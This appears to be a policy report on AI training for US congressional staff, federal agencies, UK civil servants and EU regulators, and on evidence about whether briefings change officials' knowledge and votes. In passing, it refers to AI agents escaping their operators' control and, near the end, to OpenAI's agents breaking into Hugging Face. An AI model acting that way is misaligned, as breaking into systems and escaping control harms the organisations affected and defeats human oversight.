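Using AI tools teaches staff a little about AI. Staffers told reporters that the tools occasionally invent bills. An aide who has caught a chatbot doing this knows that a confident answer can be false, and may be slower to accept a company's assurance that its product is reliable. The House version of Copilot also refuses requests to criticize politicians or parties. A trainer could use such a refusal to explain that developers can restrict what a model does, and then ask the class how anyone would check that the restriction always holds.

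An aide won't see AI's most dangerous abilities in ordinary office work, partly because developers try to block them. Asking a chatbot for a bill title doesn't show that it can find and exploit a flaw in a computer network. Months of harmless use could even leave the aide less worried about AI than the evidence justifies. Office rules don't fill this gap. The *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy* prohibits staff from exposing private information, making deepfakes or fabricating quotations. These rules are sensible, but they address misuse by staff, and an aide could follow all of them without learning how a developer might lose control of a model.

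A Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer described one aide's unofficial use of AI. The aide, a Republican, exported his phone contacts and years of text messages to a personal Claude account and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. The chatbot updates the database after each new conversation. He told the Post he was not sure what the rules allowed.

A good class could start from that case. Staff could work out what information the system can reach, who would notice if it made a mistake, and how the office would stop it. The same questions apply to an AI agent with access to a company's servers, so the exercise would connect training in AI use to frontier AI risk, which lessons on writing better prompts do not. The Senate could run it on invented data to avoid the security risk of giving an advanced tool access to real constituents' records.

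### Training in federal agencies

Federal agencies train more people at once than any of the congressional programs. The AI Training Act of 2022 requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to provide AI training, mainly for employees involved in federal purchasing. The General Services Administration (GSA) and OMB offered a first series in 2023 and a larger one from September 4 to October 29, 2024. More than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organizations registered for the second series, which had 21 sessions, according to GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024).

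GSA reported registrations rather than completions, and people often sign up for free online classes and never attend. Even if all 14,000 registrants had finished, they would be less than 1 percent of a federal civilian workforce of more than two million. Participants gave the series an average satisfaction rating of 92 percent, which suggests they enjoyed it, but GSA would have needed to test them before and after the course to find out what they learned. GSA later rebroadcast the recordings and planned to let agencies add them to their own training systems in 2025.

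The series had three tracks. The first taught employees to buy AI and manage its use, the second was for leaders who set their agency's policy, and the third covered the technical side of developing and running AI systems. The teachers came from institutions including Stanford HAI, George Washington University's law school and a technology policy center at Princeton.

The purchasing track may matter for frontier AI risk because an agency buying access to a model can require safety test results in the contract, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The official writing the contract has to know which tests to ask for and how to read the results. GSA described all three tracks as grounded in safety, transparency and trustworthiness, but those terms can apply to problems as different as a biased hiring tool and an agent that escapes its operators' control.

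GSA has since begun teaching about AI agents. Its free course, *Mastering Agentic AI Systems*, began on July 14, 2026, and met online for an hour a week over nine weeks. GSA classes it as advanced and gives credit for it in information technology, so it suits technical employees better than officials who write rules. A bill introduced in 2025 would put GSA in charge of the 2022 act's training and open it to more kinds of employees, according to congress.wiki's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*.

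The course on agents is also open to state employees, and Stanford taught California officials in 2024, but many state legislators have much less help than members of Congress. Amber Hulse, a Republican in the South Dakota Senate, has no full-time staff. She uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing bills, and many state legislatures have no rules for such use. A legislator without full-time staff who asks a chatbot to explain AI policy is learning from a product that the policy would regulate.

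## How are officials and regulators trained in the UK and the EU?

The UK's Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the civil service, runs an annual exercise in which every civil servant studies the same subject, which in 2025 was AI. The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that develop or use AI systems, including public authorities, to take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI.

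### An hour of AI for every civil servant

The UK exercise, One Big Thing, covered data in 2023 and innovation in 2024. The AI round, "AI for All", ran from October 13, 2025, to February 13, 2026, according to Modern Civil Service's *The theme for One Big Thing 2025 is AI for All* (2025). When it began, only 28 percent of civil servants felt confident using AI at work, according to research cited in Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025).

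Civil servants first took a 60-minute online course with practice exercises and examples from across government, or a version that their department had adapted. They then joined activities in their department, where they could hear from experts and colleagues about AI in their kind of work. Senior civil servants had separate lessons on leading AI adoption. HMRC, the tax authority, used a 15-minute opening module that the Cabinet Office wrote. According to HMRC's *Part 1*, the module explains what AI is, how government already uses it and why it matters to the learner's job.

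All of this training is about how to use AI. The organizers promised "practical understanding for using AI safely and responsibly at work", which usually means checking a chatbot's draft and keeping personal data out of the prompt. Neither the national outline nor HMRC's description mentions frontier AI risk. That is reasonable for most of the audience, because a passport officer doesn't need to know how a laboratory tests a model for dangerous abilities. But an official who drafts AI policy could take the same hour of training without hearing about frontier risk.

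Civil servants' worries about AI were also mostly about their own work. The Government Digital Service, the UK government's central digital unit, reported in *GDS's user research on AI in government* (2025) that they wanted to know how to handle privacy, bias, ethics, plagiarism, security and misuse. It did not list loss of human control. The service thought civil servants understood the risks well.

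### How many took part

Over 221,000 civil servants took part in AI for All, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer (Lloyd, 2026). Almost as many took part in the 2023 round, and the Cabinet Office put that turnout at 42 percent of the civil service, so AI for All probably reached about two in five civil servants.

The written answer does not define "taking part", which could mean anything from registering to finishing the course. HMRC's figures suggest that the difference matters. National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training* reports that about 9,500 of the department's 72,258 employees, or 13.2 percent, had completed part one by December 2025. The round still had about two months to run, but part one takes only 15 minutes.

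Meanwhile, HMRC had trained 25,549 people, more than a third of its staff, to use Microsoft's Copilot. Staff may be more willing to learn about a tool on their own computers than about AI in general, or their managers may have insisted on the training.

Before the round began, the trade union Prospect found that 49 percent of civil servants were not confident they would get the AI training they needed (PoliticsHome, *Nearly Half Of Civil Servants Doubt They Will Get Proper Training*, 2025). *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reported that a quarter of respondents to the civil service's annual staff survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. But that survey took place in autumn 2025, when AI for All had barely started, and saving time with a chatbot doesn't show that someone can spot its mistakes.

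### What the Cabinet Office learned from testing the 2023 round

The best evidence on One Big Thing comes from the round on data skills. It called for much more time than the AI round, with seven hours of study (including a 90-minute online course) and a team discussion with a line manager. According to the Cabinet Office's *Evaluating One Big Thing 2023* (2025), 42 percent of the civil service registered, 34 percent registered and completed some training, and only about 10 percent recorded the full seven hours. Participants logged 567,000 hours in total, or roughly two and a half hours each, though some may have studied without logging their time.

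To measure the results, the Cabinet Office invited everyone who registered to fill in a survey before and after the training, and gave an 11-question test to 288 people in one of its units, the Government People Group.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I know how to use data effectively in my day-to-day role" (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.04 |
| Aware of how data can support the role (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.12 |
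| Thinks data is relevant to the role (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.18 |
| Confident about using data (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.99 |
| Correct answers in the test (out of 11) | 6.3 | 6.9 |

The test is better evidence than the survey because people are poor judges of how much they have learned. The Cabinet Office divided the unit at random and tested one half before the training and the other half after it. Nobody had seen the questions before, so practice cannot explain the rise of 0.6 correct answers. Some of the people tested afterward had ignored the training, so those who did it may have gained more.

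Still, the test had no control group of people who took it at the same time without getting the training. Anything else that taught staff about data that autumn would also have raised the later scores. Both tests were voluntary, and if keener people volunteered for the later one, the average would have risen even if nobody had learned anything. The Cabinet Office is confident that the change was real, but this design doesn't quite support that confidence.

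Evidence of a lasting effect is weaker still. The Cabinet Office compared bookings for central data courses before and after the round, but the numbers varied too much to show a trend. Participants rated their agreement that the training was a good use of their time at an average of 3.19 out of 5, barely above neutral. Their scores for whether they would book another data course were slightly lower.

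These results suggest that AI for All's one-hour online course probably had only a modest effect. An hour on AI might achieve more than an hour on data, because civil servants seem to have started with less confidence in AI. The Cabinet Office also argues that a very small gain can be worthwhile across a huge workforce. That is plausible for everyday skills, where thousands of people each make slightly fewer mistakes. It is less persuasive for AI policy, because the quality of a bill depends on how well the few people drafting it understand the technology.

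The Cabinet Office recommended evaluating One Big Thing every year, and it did so for 2024. Its figures show that 161,152 people, 39.2 percent of those in scope, completed that year's online class on innovation. It does not appear to have published an evaluation of AI for All, but the 2023 evaluation came out 13 months after that round ended, so one on AI could still appear in 2027. That evaluation would need to measure more than confidence, since someone who trusts a chatbot too much will also report feeling confident.

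### Specialists and the 10 percent target

A much smaller program, the AI Accelerator, trains existing civil servants as machine learning engineers. In its first year 49 people graduated, according to the Government Digital Service's *One year of the AI Accelerator* (2026). The second cross-government class, which finished in January 2026, had 25 participants from 17 public bodies, who built and presented final projects. The program resembles an advanced version of training in how to use AI, because its graduates build AI tools for departments rather than write rules for AI companies.

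Get Tech Certified offers civil servants free courses from technology companies, with certificates that employers in the industry recognize. It had 10,000 learners and issued 1,132 certificates in its first three months, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of what the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told MPs in May. That is about one certificate for every nine learners, although many may still have been studying. In July the department listed the program as not yet launched, so the figures may be from a trial.

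The main target is a larger specialist workforce. The government wants digital, data and cybersecurity staff to make up 10 percent of the civil service by 2030, compared with about 5 percent now, according to Mian (2026), a letter to the Public Accounts Committee from the department's most senior civil servant. The civil service has a little over 500,000 staff, so it would need about 26,000 more specialists. The planned 2,000 digital apprenticeships would supply less than a tenth of them, and the Accelerator's graduates would add very few. Most would have to come from recruitment, or from other retraining on a much larger scale.

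Mian also told the committee that "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts". Without a forecast, the government can't tell whether it has trained enough people. The Government Digital Service doesn't control departments' hiring or pay, so it can't meet the target on its own.

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, pressed in a 2025 report for training in the operational delivery profession. These roughly 290,000 civil servants deal with the public or support those who do. The committee expects them to need skills that once belonged to digital specialists, according to Wired-Gov's *Upskill civil servants so they can effectively use artificial intelligence*. Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said buying AI platforms would not make people "magically more productive", according to City AM's *MPs urge Whitehall to prioritise AI training as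 digital gap widens*.

The National Audit Office, which audits government departments, has since called for better workforce planning in *Effective government workforce planning is key*, while public organisations try to both cut costs and recruit people with scarce digital skills. Both bodies are mainly concerned with productivity and public services. Acting on their criticisms would improve training in using AI, but would not add teaching about how to govern frontier AI.

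More money is coming for civil service training in general. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers agree £456m contracts for civil service training* (2026), ministers agreed the contracts in August 2026, partly to speed up the creation of a National School of Government and Public Services. The school would be a sensible place to teach AI policy, because officials from different departments could take the course together. A tax official doesn't need such a course, but officials working on cybersecurity, biological research and AI law could use the same lessons on what frontier models can do.

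### Regulators and Parliament

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so existing regulators apply the laws they already enforce to AI. For example, the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in banks. A civil service course reaches only some regulators' staff, because those at the medicines regulator are civil servants but those at the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator, are not.

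In 2024 the UK government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools. Shared equally among ten regulators, that would be £1 million each, enough to employ a few specialists for a few years but not to train whole organizations in depth. Regulators mostly need policy training tied to the industry they oversee. A bank inspector has to judge whether a bank can explain why its software refused a loan and, increasingly, whether it could withstand an attack by a capable AI agent. Such an attack is a frontier AI risk, even though the inspector works for a financial regulator.

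The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short, impartial policy briefings on scientific subjects for members of both houses of Parliament. The briefings suit members who already have a question and are willing to read. Unlike a course, they can't give members practice or show them what they have misunderstood. AI for All did not cover MPs and peers because they are not civil servants, but campaigners brief some of them in person on frontier AI risk.

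### What the EU's AI Act asks employers to teach

Article 4 of the AI Act places a duty concerning AI literacy on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their risks. Deployers include public authorities and agencies, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Act doesn't apply to systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes.

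A city housing office that uses AI to rank applications is a deployer under the EU AI Act, so Article 4 requires it to consider what its caseworkers already know, how they will use the ranking, and which applicants it will affect. A sensible lesson would show caseworkers how the system can go wrong and when to overrule it. Article 4 covers training in the use of AI systems, so it does not require anyone to train another official in the same city who helps write national AI policy without using AI.

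Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025, but lawmakers have already weakened it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act.

| Version | What providers and deployers have to do | Required level of literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, a sufficient level of AI literacy | "Sufficient", with no definition |
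| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Nothing binding; encouragement would replace the duty | None |
| In force since July 27, 2026 | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy | None for any individual |

Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes the November proposal. The final version is a compromise that still requires employers to act but no longer requires them to reach a given standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that employers need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

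Lawmakers gave two reasons for the change: companies and other interested parties had told them that a strict duty would not suit every organization, and data showed that it added to the paperwork, particularly for smaller firms. Those are fair points about a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer email, but the amendment also relaxed the rule for ministries and large cities. The reasons are much weaker for these bodies because they have training departments and make decisions that residents can't easily avoid.

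But the practical loss may be small, because the original rule was vague. The European technology think tank interface points out that the Act never explained what level would be sufficient. It also says that employers' courses tend to focus on productivity, while the Act is mainly concerned with reducing risk, and that published evidence for AI literacy programs is lacking. Still, under the old wording an inspector could at least have asked how an employer knew its staff had learned enough, whereas now an employer can point to the course it offered.

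The new version gives governments more to do. The Commission and the member states must support employers' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. It already had a collection of more than 40 examples from companies and public bodies, according to data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member states' representatives, must recommend common objectives. The Board could use these objectives to propose a short test that any public body could give before and after a course.

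### What national enforcers need to know

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU law, enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. They also enforce much of the rest of the Act. Article 70 requires each country to give its authorities enough permanently available staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. The staff must also know data protection law and the relevant standards. This requirement still stands because the Digital Omnibus changed only the paragraph of Article 70 about giving advice to companies.

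This rule is far more demanding than Article 4, and it concerns governing AI rather than using it. A government can satisfy it by teaching its existing inspectors or by hiring new ones. An inspector who has checked toy safety for 20 years knows how to inspect a factory and build a legal case, but may never have examined training data. A newly hired computer scientist may understand the data but have no experience with inspections or legal cases.

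Many countries probably don't have all the staff they need yet. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers wrote that member states' delays in setting up the bodies and procedures to govern AI had made compliance harder for companies. A country that sets up its authority late will usually train its inspectors late too. Governments have to review the authorities' skills and resources every year and report on resources to the Commission every two years. Those reports could show how many qualified people each authority has, if governments count only filled posts.

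National inspectors need less knowledge of frontier AI than one might expect from their job titles, because the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The Digital Omnibus refined the Office's exclusive control over AI systems built on a model from the same developer or corporate group, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. If a hospital software company builds a product on someone else's model, national authorities generally remain responsible for the product.

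National officials still have to recognize serious problems. If they suspect that a system the AI Office supervises breaks the law, they can ask the Office to investigate, but they must identify the provision and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons". The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. An official who doesn't know what a dangerous failure looks like could miss it or send a request too vague to be useful.

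### The AI Office and the Commission's own courses

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. The Commission gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked, after the news about Anthropic's Mythos model, whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models.

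Forty people is a large team for a government office, but they have a lot to supervise. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can inspect company premises, demand access to AI systems and question staff about how those systems work. It can also appoint outside experts and borrow specialists from national authorities. The amended Act calls for "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process, so it doesn't guarantee any extra posts.

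The Commission also trains the rest of its staff. *AI Literacy documents* (Schmalenberger, 2025) shows that its internal learning site offers AI packages for generalists, managers and software developers. Schmalenberger, a lawyer, had requested copies of the packages under EU transparency law. The Commission released a list of the contents but withheld parts of the material, arguing that videos showed staff members whose privacy it had to protect and that editing them would take too much work. Schmalenberger replied that the list was mostly links to public documents and outside sites such as LinkedIn Learning.

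The titles Schmalenberger quotes include "AI in your daily work - Theory" and "Guide to AI tools in the EC", which are courses on using AI. A beginner's course covers the ethics of generative AI. The request also covered material on the "risk management logic" of the AI Act and related standards, which comes closer to policy training. None of the titles mentions frontier AI risk, so a Commission official would have trouble finding a lesson on it.

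According to the European Commission, all its staff can also practice with an internal chatbot, GPT@EC, and a network of "AI champions" helps colleagues learn. The Commission surveys staff on how much they use AI tools and where they see gaps. As in the UK, the surveys can show demand for training but not whether the training worked.

The European Parliament's research service writes briefings for members, and the Parliament's panel on science and technology commissions studies and holds workshops. These serve as informal policy training, with no fixed syllabus or test. Article 4 adds little for members. When the Parliament uses AI, it is a deployer and has to support its staff's AI literacy, but elected members are not its employees. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions' use of AI, could press the Parliament to train the aides and officials who use its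 AI tools, but it could not require members to attend classes on legislation they are about to amend.

### An employer's course or a legal duty

The UK's approach is easier to evaluate than the EU's. The Cabinet Office can give one course to hundreds of thousands of people and compare their test scores, as it did on a small scale in 2023. With little extra effort, it could have randomly chosen some departments to start AI for All three months later and used them as a control group. In the EU, thousands of public bodies choose their own courses, so one city can't learn from another's failure unless somebody collects the results.

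The EU's approach has a wider reach than the UK's. Article 4 covers town halls and hospitals as well as ministries, and the companies that sell AI systems to them, while UK civil service courses don't reach local councils. A legal duty can also remain in force after a minister loses interest, whereas One Big Thing changes subject each year. But Article 4 has lost much of that advantage now that employers only have to support learning, and a council with little money could comply by providing a short video and a page of advice.

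For frontier AI risk, the UK and the EU rely mainly on small groups of specialists. The UK's AI Security Institute hires technical experts to test advanced models, and the EU has a safety unit in its AI Office. This is a sensible way to run tests, but ministers, commissioners and legislators make the final decisions, usually on the advice of officials whose own AI training was about using a chatbot. Those officials need policy training too, and there are few enough of them that the UK or the EU could teach all of its own in one lecture hall.

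## Does briefing or training officials change what they know and do?

Most programs offer attendance figures and satisfaction surveys as evidence of their effect on officials. Data Skills for Congress, a free course from the University of California, Berkeley, and the nonprofit USAFacts, is typical. According to FedScoop's *Hill staffers participate in first-ever Data Skills for Congress program*, 42 congressional staffers enrolled in the first round, 66 percent more than the organizers had aimed for. One participant reported having "learned a lot," and 87 percent said they would recommend the course to their peers.

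These figures show that staffers wanted the course and enjoyed it, but not how much they learned. People may recommend a course because of a good speaker, useful contacts or a certificate, and staffers who thought it a waste of time may have dropped out before they were surveyed. Even a sincere "I learned a lot" is weak evidence, because people new to a subject can't easily tell how much they have missed. Ratings can also be a poor guide to learning, as in the UK's 2023 data course, where test scores were higher afterward although participants were lukewarm about it.

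Researchers who study how officials use evidence often rely on self-reports too. For *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, Long, Green and colleagues asked 80 congressional staffers how much they used and valued research. The review *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* describes a pilot in which state-level policymakers considered four styles of policy brief all understandable and credible, but a reader can find a brief understandable and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

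A better test needs a control group, which the UK's data course lacked. If a lottery decides who gets the training, the trained and untrained groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how curious they were beforehand. Researchers have run such experiments with state legislators, congressional offices and new officials in Pakistan. None tested whether officials understood AI better afterward, so their relevance to AI courses depends on how similar the conditions are.

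### One-to-one briefings in a state legislature

The most detailed experiment on briefings took place in an unnamed US state legislature. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes working there as an intern for the bipartisan Veterans Caucus and briefing 76 House members individually on veterans' bills.

A lottery picked four of 16 bills for each member. At the meeting, the member got a short printed report on each bill, covering current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. One report, for example, explained that students training as military officers while at university could lose two semesters of funding, because their military courses counted toward the limit of 120 credit hours on a public scholarship. It put the cost of fixing this at more than $200,000 a year.

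Zelizer then counted how often members cosponsored the bills, which means signing up publicly as a supporter. He had briefed every member on some of the bills but not others, so he could compare each member's support for the two groups. Members cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills he had not briefed them on and 13.5 percent of those he had. The difference of 5.4 percentage points is an increase of more than 60 percent. It is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. The briefings produced roughly one extra cosponsorship for every five meetings.

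Zelizer did not test what members knew, having found them more willing to accept information than to admit they lacked it. The briefings might only have reminded members that a bill existed, so Zelizer looked separately at bills that reached a floor vote, which every member had presumably heard of. The effect was about the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for the rest (5.2), so a reminder alone probably doesn't explain it. This argument is reasonable but indirect, and some members may have signed because someone had taken the trouble to visit them.

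The briefings worked mainly on members who were already inclined to agree, which Zelizer measured by how often they had cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. Among members with an average record of backing the sponsor, a briefing raised the rate of cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 percent. It made little difference to members who rarely backed the sponsor. This pattern is less certain than the overall effect, because it was weaker and could have been due to chance when Zelizer used only records from before the experiment, which exclude first-term members.

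Briefings could also reduce support. One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error serious enough to provoke opposition from powerful interest groups, and the briefings on that bill were critical of it. Of the members briefed on it, 62 percent cosponsored the bill, compared with 78 percent of the others, and 76 percent voted for it, compared with 93 percent. Zelizer finds it reassuring that legislators care whether a proposal makes good policy. But the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some members seem to have withheld support from a sound bill because of an outdated warning. Both interpretations are tentative because they rest on one bill and about 20 briefed members.

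### When a colleague gets the briefing

Legislators often follow a better-informed colleague instead of studying a bill themselves, which political scientists call cue-taking. If cue-taking is common, a briefing for one member could influence several. Zelizer repeated the experiment the next year with 81 legislators and another 16 bills, then combined the data from both years to see whether a briefing for one member affected others in the same suite of offices.

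Members cosponsored a bill 10.4 percent of the time when Zelizer had told nobody in their suite about it. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of exposure added.

| Who got the briefing | All bills | Bills that failed in committee | Bills that reached the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member only | 4.5 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| An officemate only | 3.5 | 0.3 | 8.6 |
| Both | 11.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 |

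Having a briefed officemate had nearly 80 percent of the effect of being briefed directly (3.5 points versus 4.5). The officemate effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that members turn to a colleague when they are about to vote. When both people in a suite had been briefed on a bill, members responded more than the two separate effects would predict. The published version, Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, concludes that cues from colleagues add to other policy information rather than replacing it.

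The 80 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the second year of the experiment, when Zelizer designed the lottery specifically to detect cue-taking. In the first year, having a briefed officemate made no difference. Legislators also chose their officemates, and nobody shared an office with a member of the other party. The experiment therefore shows information passing between political allies who were often friends, and gives no reason to expect that a briefed Democrat would influence a Republican colleague.

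In the second year, an advocate from a veterans' interest group gave some of the briefings. These raised cosponsorship by an estimated 0.7 points, compared with 4.4 points for the caucus staffer's briefings that year. Both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, a campaign group's own briefings may not work as well as briefings from legislative staff.

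### A graded course for new officials in Pakistan

A trial in Pakistan tested both what officials had learned and what they chose. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, worked with a government academy that prepares officials called deputy ministers. These were about 200 people entering the civil service, not the senior politicians their job title suggests. Their average age was 27, and they had passed a highly competitive exam. *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, a World Bank blog post about the trial, wrongly describes them as "definitely not at the beginning of their careers". The mistake matters because new recruits expect to be students, while a legislator or chief of staff may not.

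The officials chose between two books, and a lottery weighted toward their choice decided which one they got. *Mastering 'Metrics* teaches how to use data to determine whether one thing causes another. *Mindsight*, a self-help book, served as the comparison. Everyone wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarizing the book chapter by chapter and the other applying it to their job. Four months after the books went out, each group watched a lecture by its book's author and discussed it. The workshop counted for 5 percent of the academy's graduation requirements, and the writers of the best essays won shopping vouchers worth up to $150.

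The academy's regular exams are the best evidence of learning because the researchers had not asked for them. Officials who had studied econometrics scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy. If scores follow a bell curve, those gains would move an average student in a class of 100 from the middle to about 21st and 31st place, respectively. Teamwork scores did not change, which makes it less likely that the trained group had simply become more enthusiastic about everything.

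The research methods exam covered hypothesis testing and regression, topics close to those in the book, so the size of that gain is not very surprising. But the gain still reflects learning, and it appeared months after the officials had done the reading. The researchers' analysis of the essays is much weaker evidence. The econometrics group used phrases such as "correlation is not causation" more often, as expected, since they had been assigned to summarize a book on that subject.

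Six months after the books went out, the officials had to choose between putting computer labs in the schools of Kuchlak, a small city, and treating the pupils for intestinal worms. People of similar rank were facing the same choice at the time. The survey recommended the labs, to discourage officials from giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The officials then read a short summary of a randomized trial that found deworming raised hourly earnings by 13 percent up to 20 years later.

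Among those trained in econometrics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent. Most of the comparison group did not change their beliefs. The trained officials responded sensibly to the size of the effect, since those who had expected less than 13 percent moved toward deworming and those who had expected more did not. Trained officials were also willing to spend about four times as much public money on randomized trials and about a third less on correlational studies.

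These choices were survey answers and did not cost anyone real money. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), the trial's entry in a public registry, lists tougher outcomes, including actual budget requests for deworming and, in a second experiment planned for 300 tax officers, how many reminder letters the officers send and how much tax they collect. Researchers register trials in advance so that they can't pick the most flattering outcomes after seeing the data. This entry dates from December 2022, more than a year after the first results came out, so it can't rule out that kind of selection for the exam scores or the survey answers.

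Even so, the trial is the best evidence that officials can learn a difficult subject and then apply it to a question they weren't taught about. The officials had to read a whole book and write about 3,000 words, and they knew that the grades could affect their next posting. Stanford's three-day boot camp for staffers covers a much broader range of material and has no exam.

### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

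Training can also change how experienced officials decide real cases. From 1976 to 1998, the Law and Economics Center, founded by the legal scholar Henry Manne, ran an intensive two-week economics course for federal judges. The center paid for the judges' stay at a beachside hotel and invited their families. Businesses and conservative foundations supplied much of the money. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, about 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

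*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compared judges' decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues who took it in other years. Attendance was not randomized, but courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. For about a decade, the course also had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge got in was partly luck.

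After the course, appeals judges used more economics language in their opinions and voted against federal labor and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. These are large changes for a two-week course, especially among experienced judges with life tenure.

A serious caveat to the result for the agencies is that, in most versions of the analysis, judges' votes had already begun to shift in the three years before they attended. Some may have signed up because their views were changing. The earlier shift disappears in a version that accounts for the influence of colleagues who had taken the course, but Ash and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that changing views led some judges to attend. The effect on judges' language also faded in the long run.

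The sentencing result is the most surprising, because the course did not emphasize criminal law. Judges may have applied the economic idea that higher prices discourage buyers to prison terms, reasoning that longer sentences discourage crime. The effect was smaller for drug offenses, which some lecturers thought should be legal. Judges did not start using more statistical language, and may have used less. They seem to have learned to think about incentives and adopted some of their teachers' opinions, without getting better at reading data.

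None of this shows that the judges made better decisions, and a supporter of strong labor laws would say that the course made their decisions worse. An exam has right answers, so a higher score is clearly an improvement, but a vote against an agency could be a mistake. Similarly, if staffers took an AI course and their members all began opposing (or supporting) limits on frontier models, that would show the course had an effect, but not whether it had taught the staffers anything true.

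### Researchers on call, and emails about AI

Many AI groups spend more time trying to get busy offices to talk to experts than running courses. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which Max Crowley and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University helped develop, does this for research on children and families. Its staff find out what congressional offices want to know, build a network of researchers who can respond quickly, and help them keep working with the offices, according to Green, Crowley and Scott in *Federal use of research evidence*.

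In a pilot from 2016 to 2018, the program matched researchers with ten congressional offices, which made 79 requests for briefs, speakers, policy analysis and similar help. A randomized trial in Congress began in 2019. A later review of the model, *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, reports that in the trial the program affected lawmakers' use of research in legislation.

Looking for research in bills is better than asking aides whether a meeting helped, because anyone can check the text. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) similarly measured how state legislators used research in public statements. But a legislator can cite a study without understanding it, and a researcher may have suggested the wording. These measures therefore reflect access to expertise better than they reflect knowledge. Access is still useful to a busy aide,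 but it leaves the office dependent on whichever experts respond.

Only one of these experiments was about AI. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others got expert information, and a control group got only background about the think tank.

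The stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the control group, and expert information did about as well, according to a summary that The Living Library reposted. Engagement meant clicking on the fact sheet or story, clicking to register for a webinar, or attending it. The absolute size of the increase depends on how many offices would have engaged anyway. If 10 in 100 would have, a 30 percent rise adds three offices per 100, but if only one in 100 would have, it adds three per 1,000. A click also shows only that someone, quite possibly an intern, was interested enough to open a link.

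The study suggests that organizers can invite legislators to training with either a technical message or a human story, without putting them off or seeming unserious. In LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers add that messages about ethical harm were as engaging as messages about economic competition, whichever party the legislator belonged to. The study did not test what legislators would learn at the webinar.

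### How much of this carries over to AI?

The legislators in Zelizer's study were unusually short of information. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. The legislature had also abolished its joint committee on veterans affairs, and the typical House member's rate of cosponsoring veterans bills then fell from 12.5 to 4.7 percent. A one-page report from an intern could therefore be the only thing a member read about a bill. On AI, members of Congress hear from hundreds of technology lobbyists, as well as universities and campaign groups. One more briefing adds less, and the next group they hear from may contradict it.

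A bigger difference is that experts disagree about some questions about AI. Nobody disputed how many credit hours a scholarship allowed, and statisticians broadly agree on what a randomized trial can show. Some facts about AI are just as firm, such as what a bill would require of a developer, what current law already covers, or what happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Zelizer's results are a fair guide to how legislators might respond to a briefing on these facts, but a poor guide to how they might respond when a briefer says that humans could lose control of frontier AI, since another expert may call the same danger remote.

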